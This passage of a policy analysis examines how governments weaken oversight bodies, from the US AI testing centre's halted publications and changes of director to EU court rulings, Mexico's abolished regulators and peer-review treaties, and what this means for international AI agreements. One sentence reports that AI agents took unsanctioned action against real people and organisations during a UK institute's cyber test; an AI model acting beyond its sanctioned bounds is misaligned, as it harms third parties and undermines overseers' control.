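A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that made an important part of AI testing secret. It told the Treasury secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

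The executive order and the halt are connected mainly by timing and subject. The order gives classified work to other agencies, but that alone does not require the centre to stop publishing unclassified work. Still, a government can reasonably classify detailed reports on cyberattacks.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted that the NSA should have a role but objected to the halt. In a letter of 26 June, he asked the White House to let the centre continue its work and publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help the whole research field, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He defended publication on commercial and patriotic grounds and did not mention foreign partners.

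Congress asked more questions in August. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

That is too sweeping, because NIST's own list includes a good deal of work since June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page evaluation of a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July. The list also has an item on that model's successor, which came out in August, and draft guides on handling incidents and on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks. The second guide is open for comment until February 2027.

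All the model assessments listed since June concern Chinese systems. If the order applied to American models, the administration may have largely kept to it while the centre went on publishing other work. The centre has therefore either resumed or never stopped publishing assessments of the models that a foreign government would least expect Washington to protect.

The missing reports are the ones that matter to country B. In the earlier example, a clean report from a reliable institute lowered B's estimate of a breach from 10% to about 1%. Without a report, the estimate stays at 10%, and B does not know whether the test went well, went badly or never took place. If A's government held back only the alarming reports, B would soon learn to treat a missing report as a warning. A ban on all reports about A's own companies hides more, because B then cannot infer anything about a particular model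 from a missing report.

A government may keep the test criteria secret as well as the results. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A treaty partner that received a certificate under this framework would not know which tests the model had passed.

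### Informal supervision by the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The evidence for this is weaker than for the dismissals, because the sources are anonymous and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. More money would help, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

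The privacy board's early history supports the critics. That board also had a prestigious place close to the president, and the White House used that closeness to rewrite the board's first report. Outsiders learned about the edits because a member with a public position resigned and testified. An engineer at the AI centre who saw a finding softened could also resign, but would probably attract less attention and could not lawfully disclose classified results.

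Informal supervision makes an oversight body less free from government direction without leaving an order for a court to review or a treaty partner to read. Of the methods used in this period, it is the one a foreign government would be least likely to discover from official sources.

### Cutting staff when a statute stands in the way

Since 2020, presidents have been able to dismiss the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. The administration could not abolish the bureau without Congress, but in 2025 it tried to dismiss most of the staff. The government argued that a much smaller bureau could still perform its legal duties, while the employees' union called the plan an unlawful shutdown.

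In February 2026 the full appeals court in Washington heard the case over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026) describes the central question as whether the executive can use working orders and job cuts to disable an agency Congress created, without changing the law. Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reported that the court later refused to immediately approve a plan to lay off about half of the remaining workforce and sent it to a trial judge for review.

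The part of independence at stake is funding, which here includes staffing. The statute has not stopped the bureau from being weakened, but it has given the union something to enforce and delayed the layoffs by more than a year. Nobody could bring quite the same case for the AI testing centre, because it has no statutory duties that a judge could compare with its staffing. Its parent department could cut it to a handful of people and still truthfully say that it existed.

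A foreign partner could use court filings to follow the bureau's decline. Staff losses at the AI centre would show up mainly as fewer or worse reports.

### Putting a regulator to work on the president's programme

A president can also direct how a regulator uses its money and powers without taking them away. In February 2025, Trump ordered agencies that had been independent, including the FTC, to submit important rules for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. He argued that officials who use executive power should answer to an elected president, and the Supreme Court later gave much the same justification for its decision in *Slaughter*.

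President Trump's AI action plan of July 2025 called for a review of FTC investigations and settlements that might burden AI innovation. That December, the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could produce fake customer reviews. The commission said its complaint had been legally inadequate and cited the president's plan. Two Republican commissioners had dissented from the case in 2024, so the commission might have changed course without instruction.

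Trump's clearest instruction to the FTC came in an executive order of 11 December 2025. It gave the agency's chair 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. Trump's stated aims were to avoid fifty different state regimes and to stop states from building ideological bias into AI.

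Whether this federal ban ever overrides a state law is a legal question, and an independent commission might have concluded that it never does. The order directed the FTC to say when the ban overrides state law, which presupposes that it sometimes does. Since *Slaughter*, commissioners who refuse such an assignment have had no protection from removal, so the commission has also lost its freedom from direction.

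An FTC statement opposing state AI laws cannot overturn them by itself, because that decision belongs to the courts, but it could still discourage states from enforcing them. This matters to foreign partners because state officials are one of the few substitutes for a federal regulator that answers to the president. If the FTC also relaxes its own enforcement, both safeguards weaken.

A foreign government could read the order as soon as the White House published it, but would find it harder to tell whether the FTC had lost its independence or only changed its priorities.

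### Which losses a partner could see

The table compares how each change became public, along with the part of independence it affected.

| Change | Part of independence affected | How a foreign partner could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy board loses its quorum, January 2025 | Removal | Press reports within days, then court rulings |
| Cyber Safety Review Board loses its members, January 2025 | Removal and appointment | Press reports within days; the unfinished findings stay unknown |
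| AI institute gets a new mission, June 2025 | Direction | Official announcement |
| FTC's chair must write an AI policy statement, December 2025 | Direction | Published executive order |
| AI centre loses two directors, April–July 2026 | Removal, then appointment | Press reports, with little explanation |
| AI centre reportedly stops publishing some evaluations, June 2026 | Freedom to publish | A newspaper report and a gap in the publications |
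| AI centre reports to the White House, autumn 2026 | Direction | Anonymous former officials |
| Consumer bureau faces mass layoffs, 2025–2026 | Funding | Court filings |

An executive usually has to act openly to disable an oversight body that is protected by formal rules. Trump had to dismiss the privacy board's members by name because they had fixed terms, and they could take him to court. The AI centre's staff have no fixed terms or right to publish, so the White House could reportedly change what they release and whom they answer to without a formal decision. Partners to an agreement therefore get the least warning of changes to the least protected body, which in AI is also the one they most need to watch.

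Journalists and litigants can report only the interference they find out about, so quiet interference may be more common than the table suggests. It may also be rarer than critics think, since a gap in an office's publications can have an innocent cause, especially if the office has a small budget and no permanent head.

### Joint testing with other countries

There is no public evidence that any foreign institute has withdrawn from joint testing with the centre because of its new mission, its changes of director or its halt in publication.

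In September 2025, three months after the first name change, OpenAI said that the American and British institutes had both tested its products for security weaknesses. In December the American centre hosted members of the international network in San Diego. NIST says that its participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence, a narrower purpose than the one the network's founders adopted in 2024. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026.

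That month the British and American institutes also published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model trailed the leading American models in cyber capabilities. It came out shortly after the model's release on 16 July, at about the time Fall resigned. The two institutes evidently work well together, since they finished the evaluation within days while one of them was losing its director.

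But a joint test of Kimi K3 is an easy case for cooperation, because Britain and the United States both want to know what Chinese models can do and neither government has a Chinese company to protect. It would be harder to cooperate on a report that embarrassed a leading American company, and NIST's list includes no joint evaluation of an American model since the reported June order. The two institutes may still test American models together in private, in which case Britain would have the results but the public and other countries would not.

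Britain also depends less on the American centre than most partners do, because its institute, UK AISI, has a much larger budget and its own access to leading models. UK AISI also still publishes awkward findings. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. A country without such an institute has to rely on what the US government releases or ask Britain.

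## Do international obligations protect national bodies?

No international rule prevented the changes at the American AI centre. In some other fields, governments have promised each other that certain national bodies will be independent, and a few have then acted against those bodies. The results have varied with who could enforce the promise, ranging from a court annulling an official's suspension to a government only having to answer written questions from its peers.

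### Germany and the meaning of "complete independence"

The EU has some of the strictest rules. Its 1995 data protection directive, since replaced by a regulation, required each member state to have supervisory authorities that act "with complete independence". In Germany, state governments scrutinized the authorities that supervised private companies and could influence or even replace those authorities' decisions. The system was nearly thirty years old, and the European Commission did not have to show that any state had abused it.

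In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the German government argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) that the authorities needed to be independent only of the companies they supervised. It also argued that democracy requires officials with power over citizens and companies to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned similarly in *Slaughter* sixteen years later. The CJEU was not persuaded, noting that a parliament or government may still appoint the authorities' leaders, that legislators may define their powers and demand reports, and that courts can review what they do.

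The judges held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach the directive. An authority might practise "prior compliance", deciding according to what it expects the government to want. A state government might also want leniency for a company that matters to the local economy, or access to a company's data for tax or police work.

The ruling declared a breach and left Germany to fix it. Thirteen months later, the Commission was still formally asking Germany to comply, according to a notice reposted by the privacy blogger Dissent (2011) in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*. The German states then freed their authorities from this scrutiny, which gave the regulators a protection they had never had. But Germany was defending an old administrative habit, and a government that wants to get rid of a particular official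 is harder to bring into compliance.

### The Hungarian supervisor who did not come back

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a term of six years. Parliament could end the term early only on narrow grounds and by a two-thirds vote. Viktor Orbán's government, which took office in 2010, avoided that procedure by writing a new constitution. The constitution's transitional provisions ended Jóri's term on 31 December 2011, and a new authority took over his work the next day. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi, whom the prime minister had proposed, to run it for nine years.

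Hungary argued that it had changed its model of supervision and that the new authority was free to work without instructions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). A country may reorganise its authority, but it must let the supervisor serve the full term, because officials who can lose their jobs in a reorganisation may start complying in advance with what the government wants. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, so the change of structure did not justify ending the term early. Hungary also could not rely on its constitution, because a member state cannot use any domestic law to justify breaking EU law.

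Under the CJEU's rule, a minister could not remove the director of an AI testing institute by giving the institute a new name and legal form. Without the rule, ministers would be very tempted to use this loophole.

The judgment did much less for Jóri. Hungary had argued that it could comply only by dismissing Péterfalvi early, which would repeat the offence. The judges replied that the steps needed to comply were not part of the case. Privacy Laws & Business inferred in *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal* that Hungary should reinstate Jóri, but the judgment contains no such order. Jóri's term had less than six months left when the court ruled. He did not return, and Péterfalvi stayed. A government that removes an official therefore has a reason to appoint a successor quickly, because it can then argue that reinstating the old official would violate the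 successor's independence.

The Commission got more from Hungary before the case reached court. In January 2012 it also complained that the new law offered too many ways to remove the authority's head and gave the president and prime minister a role in the process. Hungary changed those provisions on 2 April, within a month of a formal warning. This was an improvement for the new authority, but the government presumably gave up little, since the changes protected an official the prime minister had just chosen.

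### A central bank governor who did

National central bank governors have stronger protection. Smits explains in *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* that a person who thinks a national measure breaks EU law normally has to start in a national court. A governor who is removed from office, or the European Central Bank (ECB), can instead go straight to the CJEU, which can annul the national decision itself.

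In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties while it investigated him for bribery. He and the European Central Bank challenged the ban at the Court of Justice of the European Union. These were the first cases under the procedure for contesting a governor's removal, according to the Court's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019). The judges treated even a temporary ban as removal from office and asked whether there were sufficient signs of serious misconduct. They annulled the ban because Latvia offered no evidence in its written submissions and the documents it sent after the hearing did not support the accusation.

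The CJEU annulled the ban on 26 February 2019, and Rimšēvičs returned to work at the bank the next morning after just over a year away (The Baltic Times' *Rimsevics returns to work at Bank of Latvia* (2019)). The ruling left the other restrictions in place, including a ban on leaving Latvia without permission, although his job included a seat on the ECB's Governing Council in Frankfurt. It also left the criminal case to the Latvian courts. In December 2023 one of them found him guilty and sentenced him to six years in prison, a verdict he could still appeal (The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023)).

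Rimšēvičs's conviction makes him an awkward example for supporters of independent bodies, and it is not clear that Latvia's executive was hostile to the central bank. But the CJEU required Latvia to produce evidence before removing him, without declaring him innocent, and Latvia had over a year to do so. The US Supreme Court took a similar approach to the allegations against Lisa Cook, except that she stayed in office during the litigation.

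The ECB's part in the case may matter most for AI agreements. The ECB relied on the Latvian governor as a member of its council, and EU law let it sue over his suspension. If country A and country B adopted a similar rule, B could challenge the dismissal of A's testing director without waiting for the director to sue. They would also need what no AI agreement yet has, a court that both had agreed to obey, as EU members already had.

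### Mexico's regulators and the threat of trade penalties

Outside the EU, a trade agreement is one of the few ways to impose a material penalty on a country that breaks a promise to keep a regulator independent. Under the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), a member can take another to a dispute panel for breaking an enforceable rule and may eventually suspend trade benefits. Mexico tested this protection when it abolished several autonomous bodies in a constitutional reform published on 20 December 2024.

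The bodies included the telecoms regulator (IFT), the competition commission (Cofece) and the institute for transparency and data protection (INAI). Former president Andrés Manuel López Obrador had long attacked them as expensive and too close to private interests. Opportimes' *EU Telecommunications Industry* (2021) reports that an American industry group warned in 2021 that abolishing the telecoms regulator would violate the USMCA. The regulator survived that year, but the warning may have contributed little, since López Obrador lacked the votes to amend the constitution. His party and its allies won those votes in 2024.

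The agreement treats the three bodies very differently. Its telecoms chapter (International Trade Administration, 2023) requires each country's regulator to be separate from telephone companies. A footnote adds that Mexico's regulator "is autonomous from the Executive Branch of government" and independent in its decisions and functioning, "as set out in existing Mexican law". The United States and Canada made no equivalent promise.

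Mexico could argue that the footnote merely describes the law at the time, which it remained free to change. But the footnote seems better read as binding, because otherwise it would have little purpose. The Wilson Center's *President Sheinbaum’s Telecommunications Recipe* also notes that all three countries had the IFT in mind when they agreed to the footnote, and another footnote in the same chapter names the institute. Still, "autonomous" is vague enough to give Mexico a defence.

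The International Trade Administration's *Competition Policy* (2023) describes much weaker obligations in the USMCA's competition chapter. Each country must maintain a competition authority, but the authority need not be independent of the government. Members can request consultations on competition matters but cannot take them to a dispute panel. The USMCA gave INAI even less protection, because its digital trade chapter calls for a legal framework to protect personal data but does not require an independent body to oversee it.

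These differences affected the reform. The original bill would have given the IFT's work to a ministry, which would appear to violate the USMCA, according to Mexico News Daily's *Economy Minister*. In November 2024 the lower house proposed changes to ensure compliance, according to Developing Telecoms' *Mexico's telecoms regulator is almost abolished*. A senior deputy from the governing party promised that the replacement would "comply exactly" with the agreement.

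It is doubtful that the replacement regulator has the independence the USMCA requires. The constitutional reform moved telecoms regulation to a new digital agency inside the executive, according to Access Partnership's *What the abolition of Mexico’s telecoms and competition regulators means* (2024). A law of July 2025 created a separate telecoms commission within that agency. Pérez-Llorca's *Reconfiguration of the Telecommunications Sector* (2025) says the commission's legal status is intended to provide the required independence. The commission has technical and operational autonomy, but President Claudia Sheinbaum appoints its five members, according to Mexico Business News' *Telecom Reform Published; IFT to Be Dissolved*. In the terms used for AI testing institutes, it has some functional independence, but the executive controls its appointments and its parent agency.

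Cofece's work went to a new competition authority linked to the economy ministry. INAI fared worst, because its functions moved to the federal executive, mostly to an anti-corruption ministry. When a department refuses to give a citizen a document, the citizen now has to appeal to another part of the same executive whose secrecy INAI used to challenge.

The contrast suggests that the trade agreement helped, since the two regulators it mentions got specialised successors and the institute it does not mention did not. But the outcomes do not closely follow the treaty's wording. The treaty protects telecoms more strongly than competition, yet the new competition authority has its own legal personality and is formally more separate from its ministry than the telecoms commission is from the digital agency. Investors also care more about telecoms and competition than about requests for government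 documents, so Mexico had reasons to treat those two regulators better even without a treaty.

Mexico changed its plans before anyone could bring a case, so any protection the agreement gave came from the threat of a penalty. That threat depends on another member being willing to carry it out. A US government that told its own Supreme Court that regulators must answer to the president would be in an odd position defending the autonomy of regulators in Mexico. It might still complain if American telephone companies were losing money, but it would be doing so to protect the companies rather than the regulator.

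### How peers judge a human rights commissioner

Some international bodies can impose only a loss of status. Most countries have a national human rights institution, such as an ombudsman or a commission. A set of UN standards called the Paris Principles requires these institutions to be independent and effective. A committee of their peers gives each institution "A" status if it fully complies with the principles or "B" status if it partly complies.

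Hungary's commissioner for fundamental rights lost its A status in 2022. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human rights group, reports that the peer reviewers downgraded the office because it had been inactive in politically sensitive areas, which they took as a sign that it lacked independence. It had not effectively addressed problems facing groups including ethnic minorities, LGBT people, refugees and migrants. Parliament had elected the commissioner, Ákos Kozma, in 2019. The government had little reason to object to what he did, so nobody had to dismiss him or cut his budget.

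An institution with B status can attend its peers' meetings only as an observer and cannot take an active part in the UN Human Rights Council, according to Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian Ombudsman demoted by his foreign colleagues*. The penalty therefore falls on the institution, where it would hurt an ambitious commissioner who wanted to criticise the government abroad. It does little harm to a government that prefers the commissioner to stay quiet.

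The downgrade does not seem to have changed much. In June 2025 the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (2025) still listed the institution among those the government had taken over. In May 2026, eight months after Kozma's term was due to end, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026) wrote that the commissioner "no longer fulfils its mandate effectively". Both groups were longstanding critics of the Orbán government, but the peer committee had itself reached a similar conclusion.

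Accreditation was more useful as a source of information. A foreign government that knew nothing about Hungarian politics could learn from one letter that experienced colleagues no longer considered the commissioner fully independent. The committee also scrutinizes institutions outside obviously authoritarian countries. GANHRI's *Sub-Committee on Accreditation Report* (2023) recommends removing the accreditation of the institutions in Russia and Myanmar, and opens a special review of Britain's equality commission.

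Something similar might work for AI testing institutes, whose staff already know each other through their international network. Technical colleagues would probably notice a decline in the quality of an institute's work before diplomats did. B's ministers would then at least have a warning. But the downgraded institute might also lose its place in joint exercises, one of the few ways outsiders can see how it works.

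### Two bribery decisions

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention protects enforcement decisions more than the institutions that make them. Its members must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials. Article 5 bars them from letting national economic interest or relations with other states influence investigations and prosecutions. Teams from other member countries examine how each member applies the convention, and that member cannot veto the published report.

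In December 2006 Britain's Serious Fraud Office dropped its investigation into arms sales by the British company BAE Systems to Saudi Arabia. The Saudi government had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and Prime Minister Tony Blair had urged the attorney general to consider the danger. The office's director said he had stopped the case to protect British lives. Campaigners sued, and the High Court ruled in 2008 that he had acted unlawfully by giving in to a threat. The House of Lords, then the highest court, reversed that ruling three months later. The Lords did not have to settle what Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention meant, because the director had said he would have made the same decision even if it broke that article.

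The OECD's examiners continued to press Britain, and in October 2008 they published a very critical report, warning that foreign partners and development banks might have to check British companies more carefully. In 2010 Parliament passed a much stronger law, the Bribery Act, under which prosecutors no longer needed the attorney general's consent to bring a foreign bribery case. Peer review thus appears to have helped protect later cases from political pressure, although the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi investigation. British campaigners and law reformers had wanted a new law for years, so the examiners deserve only part of the credit.

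The United States had done more than any other country to bring about the convention, but on 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a 180-day pause in new investigations under the American law against foreign bribery, unless the attorney general made an exception. He argued that excessive enforcement was harming American competitiveness, an argument close to the economic considerations that Article 5 rules out. Enforcement resumed in June under guidelines that favour cases in which bribery has hurt American companies.

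The pause was a clear example of a president directing prosecutors rather than an attack on an independent body, because American federal prosecutors work for the Justice Department. The convention is meant to keep politics out of individual cases while leaving prosecutors inside the executive, and the American order shows how openly a president can test that arrangement. There is no evidence that the prospect of peer review shortened the pause.

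### The dismissal of an American nuclear commissioner

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court did not decide *Slaughter* until a year later.

The United States belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires every member to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence and resources. Members must also keep the regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. The convention does not regulate dismissals. The most plausible argument that Hanson's removal breached it is that the president was using his control of the regulator to promote nuclear power. The month before the removal, Trump had ordered a sweeping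 reform of the commission to speed up licensing, which gives the argument some support, but it would be hard to prove.

Each member of the Convention on Nuclear Safety reports on itself, and the other members ask questions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, completed in August 2025, states that commissioners "may only be removed" for the three statutory reasons. The statute does say this, but President Trump had ignored it two months earlier when he fired Hanson. The report's section on the regulator's independence does not mention Hanson. It does disclose Trump's February 2025 order on White House review of agencies' rules, and states that the commission was still evaluating it.

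The other governments had a good opportunity to ask about Hanson's dismissal. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) records that members sent one another 5,481 written questions before their April 2026 meeting in Vienna, and that only 79 went unanswered. Some of the questions may have been about Hanson, but the report does not describe them individually. Its list of common problems mentions regulatory independence only in connection with stable funding.

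The procedure discourages confrontation. Groups of countries agree on each national review by consensus, which presumably allows the country under review to resist harsh wording. The meeting's president also stressed the need for a technical and "non-political environment". This helps Russian and Ukrainian engineers sit in the same room, but it also makes it easy to treat a national president's dismissal of a commissioner as outside the meeting's scope. Thirteen members submitted no report, and the meeting responded by encouraging fuller participation.

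Hanson did not return. The commission was back to five members by the spring of 2026, the National Law Review noted, so it never became a commission in name only. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, defended its independence that March, though the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk reforms, roles at Day 1 of RIC 2026* (2026) acknowledged that the overhaul had led some people to question that independence. According to VATESI's *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the next review meeting is due in April 2029, which is three months after Trump's term ends.

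### How much the cases can prove

The table lists the cases roughly from the strongest enforcement to the weakest.

| Rule | Enforcement | Act against the body | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU statute on central banks | CJEU can annul a removal | Latvia suspends its governor, 2018 | Back at work after a year; the criminal case continued |
| EU data protection directive | CJEU can declare a breach; fines possible later | Hungary ends its supervisor's term, 2011 | Breach declared; better protection for his successor; no reinstatement |
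| EU data protection directive | The same | None; long-standing state scrutiny in Germany | Breach declared; the states freed their authorities |
| USMCA telecoms chapter | Dispute panel, then trade penalties | Mexico abolishes its regulator, 2024–2025 | New commission inside the executive |
| USMCA competition chapter | Consultations only | Mexico abolishes its competition commission, 2024–2025 | New authority linked to the economy ministry |
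| No USMCA rule on a transparency body | None | Mexico abolishes its transparency institute, 2024–2025 | Functions moved to the executive |
| Paris Principles | Peers can lower or remove accreditation | Hungary's commissioner avoids sensitive issues | Downgraded in 2022; similar criticism in 2026 |
| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | Published peer review without a veto | Britain drops the BAE case, 2006 | Case stayed closed; stronger law in 2010 |
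| OECD Anti-Bribery Convention | The same | The US pauses enforcement, 2025 | Enforcement resumed on narrower terms |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Peer review by consensus | The US dismisses a commissioner, 2025 | No reinstatement |

These ten hand-picked examples cannot establish that stronger enforcement produces better protection, even though the last column fits that conclusion. The strongest rules all come from the EU, whose members have many other reasons to obey its court, including money and access to a huge market. As with arms inspections, governments may accept strict enforcement mainly where they expect to comply anyway. The examples may also make strong rules look weaker than they are, because a rule that deters every government from testing it leaves no case to study.

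Comparisons within one country are more informative because the government is the same. Hungary rewrote its rules on dismissing the new data protection head within weeks of a formal warning from the European Commission, but it made no similar concession on human rights during four years of B status. Even here, the offences differed. A court can easily see that an official lost his job before his term ended, but it has much less evidence to go on when a commissioner stays in his post and avoids difficult subjects.

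Rimšēvičs's return shows that international law can put a national official back in his post, but after Jóri's case it is clear that a win in a powerful court may not be enough to do so. In the earlier illustration, a ruling that arrives after two years and leaves the successor in place adds little to *k*, which is what a government loses by overriding a body. A government that mainly wants a particular official gone may accept that loss.

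The Framework Convention on AI would rank near the bottom of the table. Its requirement that oversight bodies act independently is firmer than anything in the nuclear convention, but its enforcement is weaker. The nuclear convention has a fixed cycle of reports, written questions and meetings, whereas the AI treaty lets the Conference of the Parties decide how closely to examine what governments submit. If the Conference adopted a similar cycle, the treaty would rank roughly level with the nuclear convention, under which a government that dismisses a regulator faces nothing worse than questions.

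The same body could have much stronger protection inside the EU. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and the Commission can take a member state to the CJEU for breaching that requirement. The court would have to decide whether those words protect an official's full term, as "complete independence" did. Officials doing the same work in Norway, Britain or Japan under the Framework Convention alone could not rely on that court.

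## Which designs hold up against a hostile executive?

Governments that are not subject to such a court have to build the protection into the oversight body or into the agreement that relies on it. Most designs protect against one kind of hostile act by an executive but not another. The questions for each design are which hostile act it blocks, what drawbacks it has, and how an executive could defeat it.

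### The body's legal home

In the United States, the safest place for an oversight body after *Slaughter* is probably the legislature, which may still have independent agencies of its own. One is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term.

An AI testing body in the legislative branch would have similar protection against dismissals, but little power over companies. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so this body could not fine a developer or delay a release. It could still audit the executive branch's own testing. The GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, and its auditors could check whether the Commerce Department's testing centre ran the tests it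 reported and whether anyone softened the results. If Congress published that audit, Country B might value it almost as much as an independent test.

Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* discusses a similar move for the internal watchdogs of federal departments, to protect them from interference and retaliation. The drawback is that an inspector who works for Congress has to request documents that one inside the department could get directly.

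A president still has ways to weaken such a body. The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a presidential appointee, even though the office works for Congress, as the watchdog group CREW notes in *The changing of GAO's guard*. The last head, Gene Dodaro, finished his term in December 2025. Before he left, the legal publication Lawfare warned that the administration might reject the authority of any acting successor or tell agencies to disregard the GAO's requests. A conservative group was also suing, arguing that the GAO belongs to the executive branch. A legislature can also weaken its own auditor. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by about half, although the final law kept it level.

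Early court decisions have somewhat favored legislative officials. In May 2025, Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress, a day after her office released a draft report on AI training. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court let her keep working during her lawsuit but did not rule on its merits. The Court had refused to let Slaughter and Wilcox keep working during theirs.

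A tribunal that only decides disputes has perhaps an even chance of keeping removal protection. *Slaughter* left the question open for bodies such as the Tax Court, and when the Supreme Court last applied *Humphrey's Executor*, in 1958, it protected a commission that only decided war claims. But the *Slaughter* majority also described the FTC's in-house judging as executive. A tribunal could stop a minister from overruling a particular finding. However, it can act only when somebody brings a case, and a developer will appeal against a refusal but never a lenient approval. An executive could keep the tribunal idle by approving everything, unless the law also let rivals or foreign governments appeal.

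An agency modelled on the Federal Reserve is the least likely to keep removal protection, because an AI board has no founding-era precedent. The Federal Reserve's independent income is still worth copying, because it is lawful even without removal protection. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that legislators could not cut off its funding. In February 2025, however, the bureau's acting director declined the next payment. A fee that each developer pays directly to the testers would be harder to refuse.

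A more modest option is to leave the testing centre where it is and write it into law. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would do this, making it harder for a commerce secretary to close the centre or change its purpose by announcement. But the director of NIST, or someone he picks, would head the centre. The bill would allow but not require the centre to carry out evaluations, give it no express right to publish them, and not oblige companies to share anything. The section would also expire after six years, so a president who wanted to get rid of the centre could wait for its legal protection to lapse.

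Other countries have more freedom to protect the heads of oversight bodies from removal. Britain's chief public auditor is an officer of the House of Commons, and a government can remove him only if both Houses of Parliament agree. Parliament could give the head of the AI Security Institute the same status. The main weakness would be that a British government usually controls the Commons.

### Rules on who must agree before a board acts

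Congress can no longer stop a president from dismissing most commissioners, but it can make the dismissals less useful. After *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service listed several ways to do this. Congress could take powers back from an agency or divide them among several agencies, require Senate confirmation for more officials, set a higher quorum, or require more than a simple majority for important votes.

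Nielson and Walker (2023), in *Congress's Anti-Removal Power*, argue that Senate confirmation deters removals because a president will hesitate to dismiss an official if the Senate may refuse to confirm a successor. This probably protects boards better than single directors, because federal law lets a president name acting heads of many agencies but not acting members of most independent boards. The deterrent fails if the Senate is loyal to the president, or if the president is happy to leave the seats empty.

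In the earlier example of a five-member AI commission, a president could dismiss the three members who opposed a model and let the other two license it. If the quorum is four and a licence needs four votes, the remaining two cannot act. To get the licence, the president would have to persuade the Senate to confirm at least two new members who will vote for it. Whether the deadlock suits the president depends on what the law allows while the commission cannot act.

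If companies may instead release a model unless the commission objects within 60 days, the same dismissals leave the commission without the quorum it needs to object, and the model goes on sale. The high quorum that hindered the president under the licensing rule now helps him. Something similar happened to the privacy board, whose main power was to report. Once it lost its quorum, it could no longer issue reports of its own. A high quorum protects B only if a model stays off the market when the commission makes no decision.

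Such rules cause delay, and the Congressional Research Service warns that they could stop an agency from acting at all. Two stubborn commissioners could block every licence in the example. An empty board would hold up harmless medical models along with dangerous ones, and companies would soon ask Congress to abolish it. A president could also get round the rule by nominating a supporter who belongs to the other party in name only, or by telling prosecutors to ignore companies that release models without a licence.

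### The form of the agreement

The legal form of an agreement affects who can end it. Oona Hathaway argued in *Treaties' End* (2008) that the United States should make most of its international agreements by ordinary statute instead of by treaty, which requires two-thirds of the Senate. Part of her case was that statutory agreements are more reliable, because she thought a president could withdraw from a treaty without Congress but not from an agreement Congress had approved by statute. Curtis Bradley disagreed in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements* (2018), where he saw no persuasive reason to treat the two differently if presidents may already end treaties on their own.

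In practice, US presidents do end treaties alone. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court declined to stop him. Congress later required 120 days' warning before a withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory. The first Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department then called the requirement unconstitutional.

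| Form | Who makes it for the United States | Who can end it | Typical speed | What stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president | The notice period, often three to twelve months | Any statute that carries it out |
| Agreement approved by statute | The president and majorities in both houses | Disputed between Hathaway and Bradley | The notice period | The statute, until Congress repeals it |
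| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | The president | The notice period, if there is one | Usually nothing |
| Non-binding memorandum | A department | Either side | A day | Nothing |

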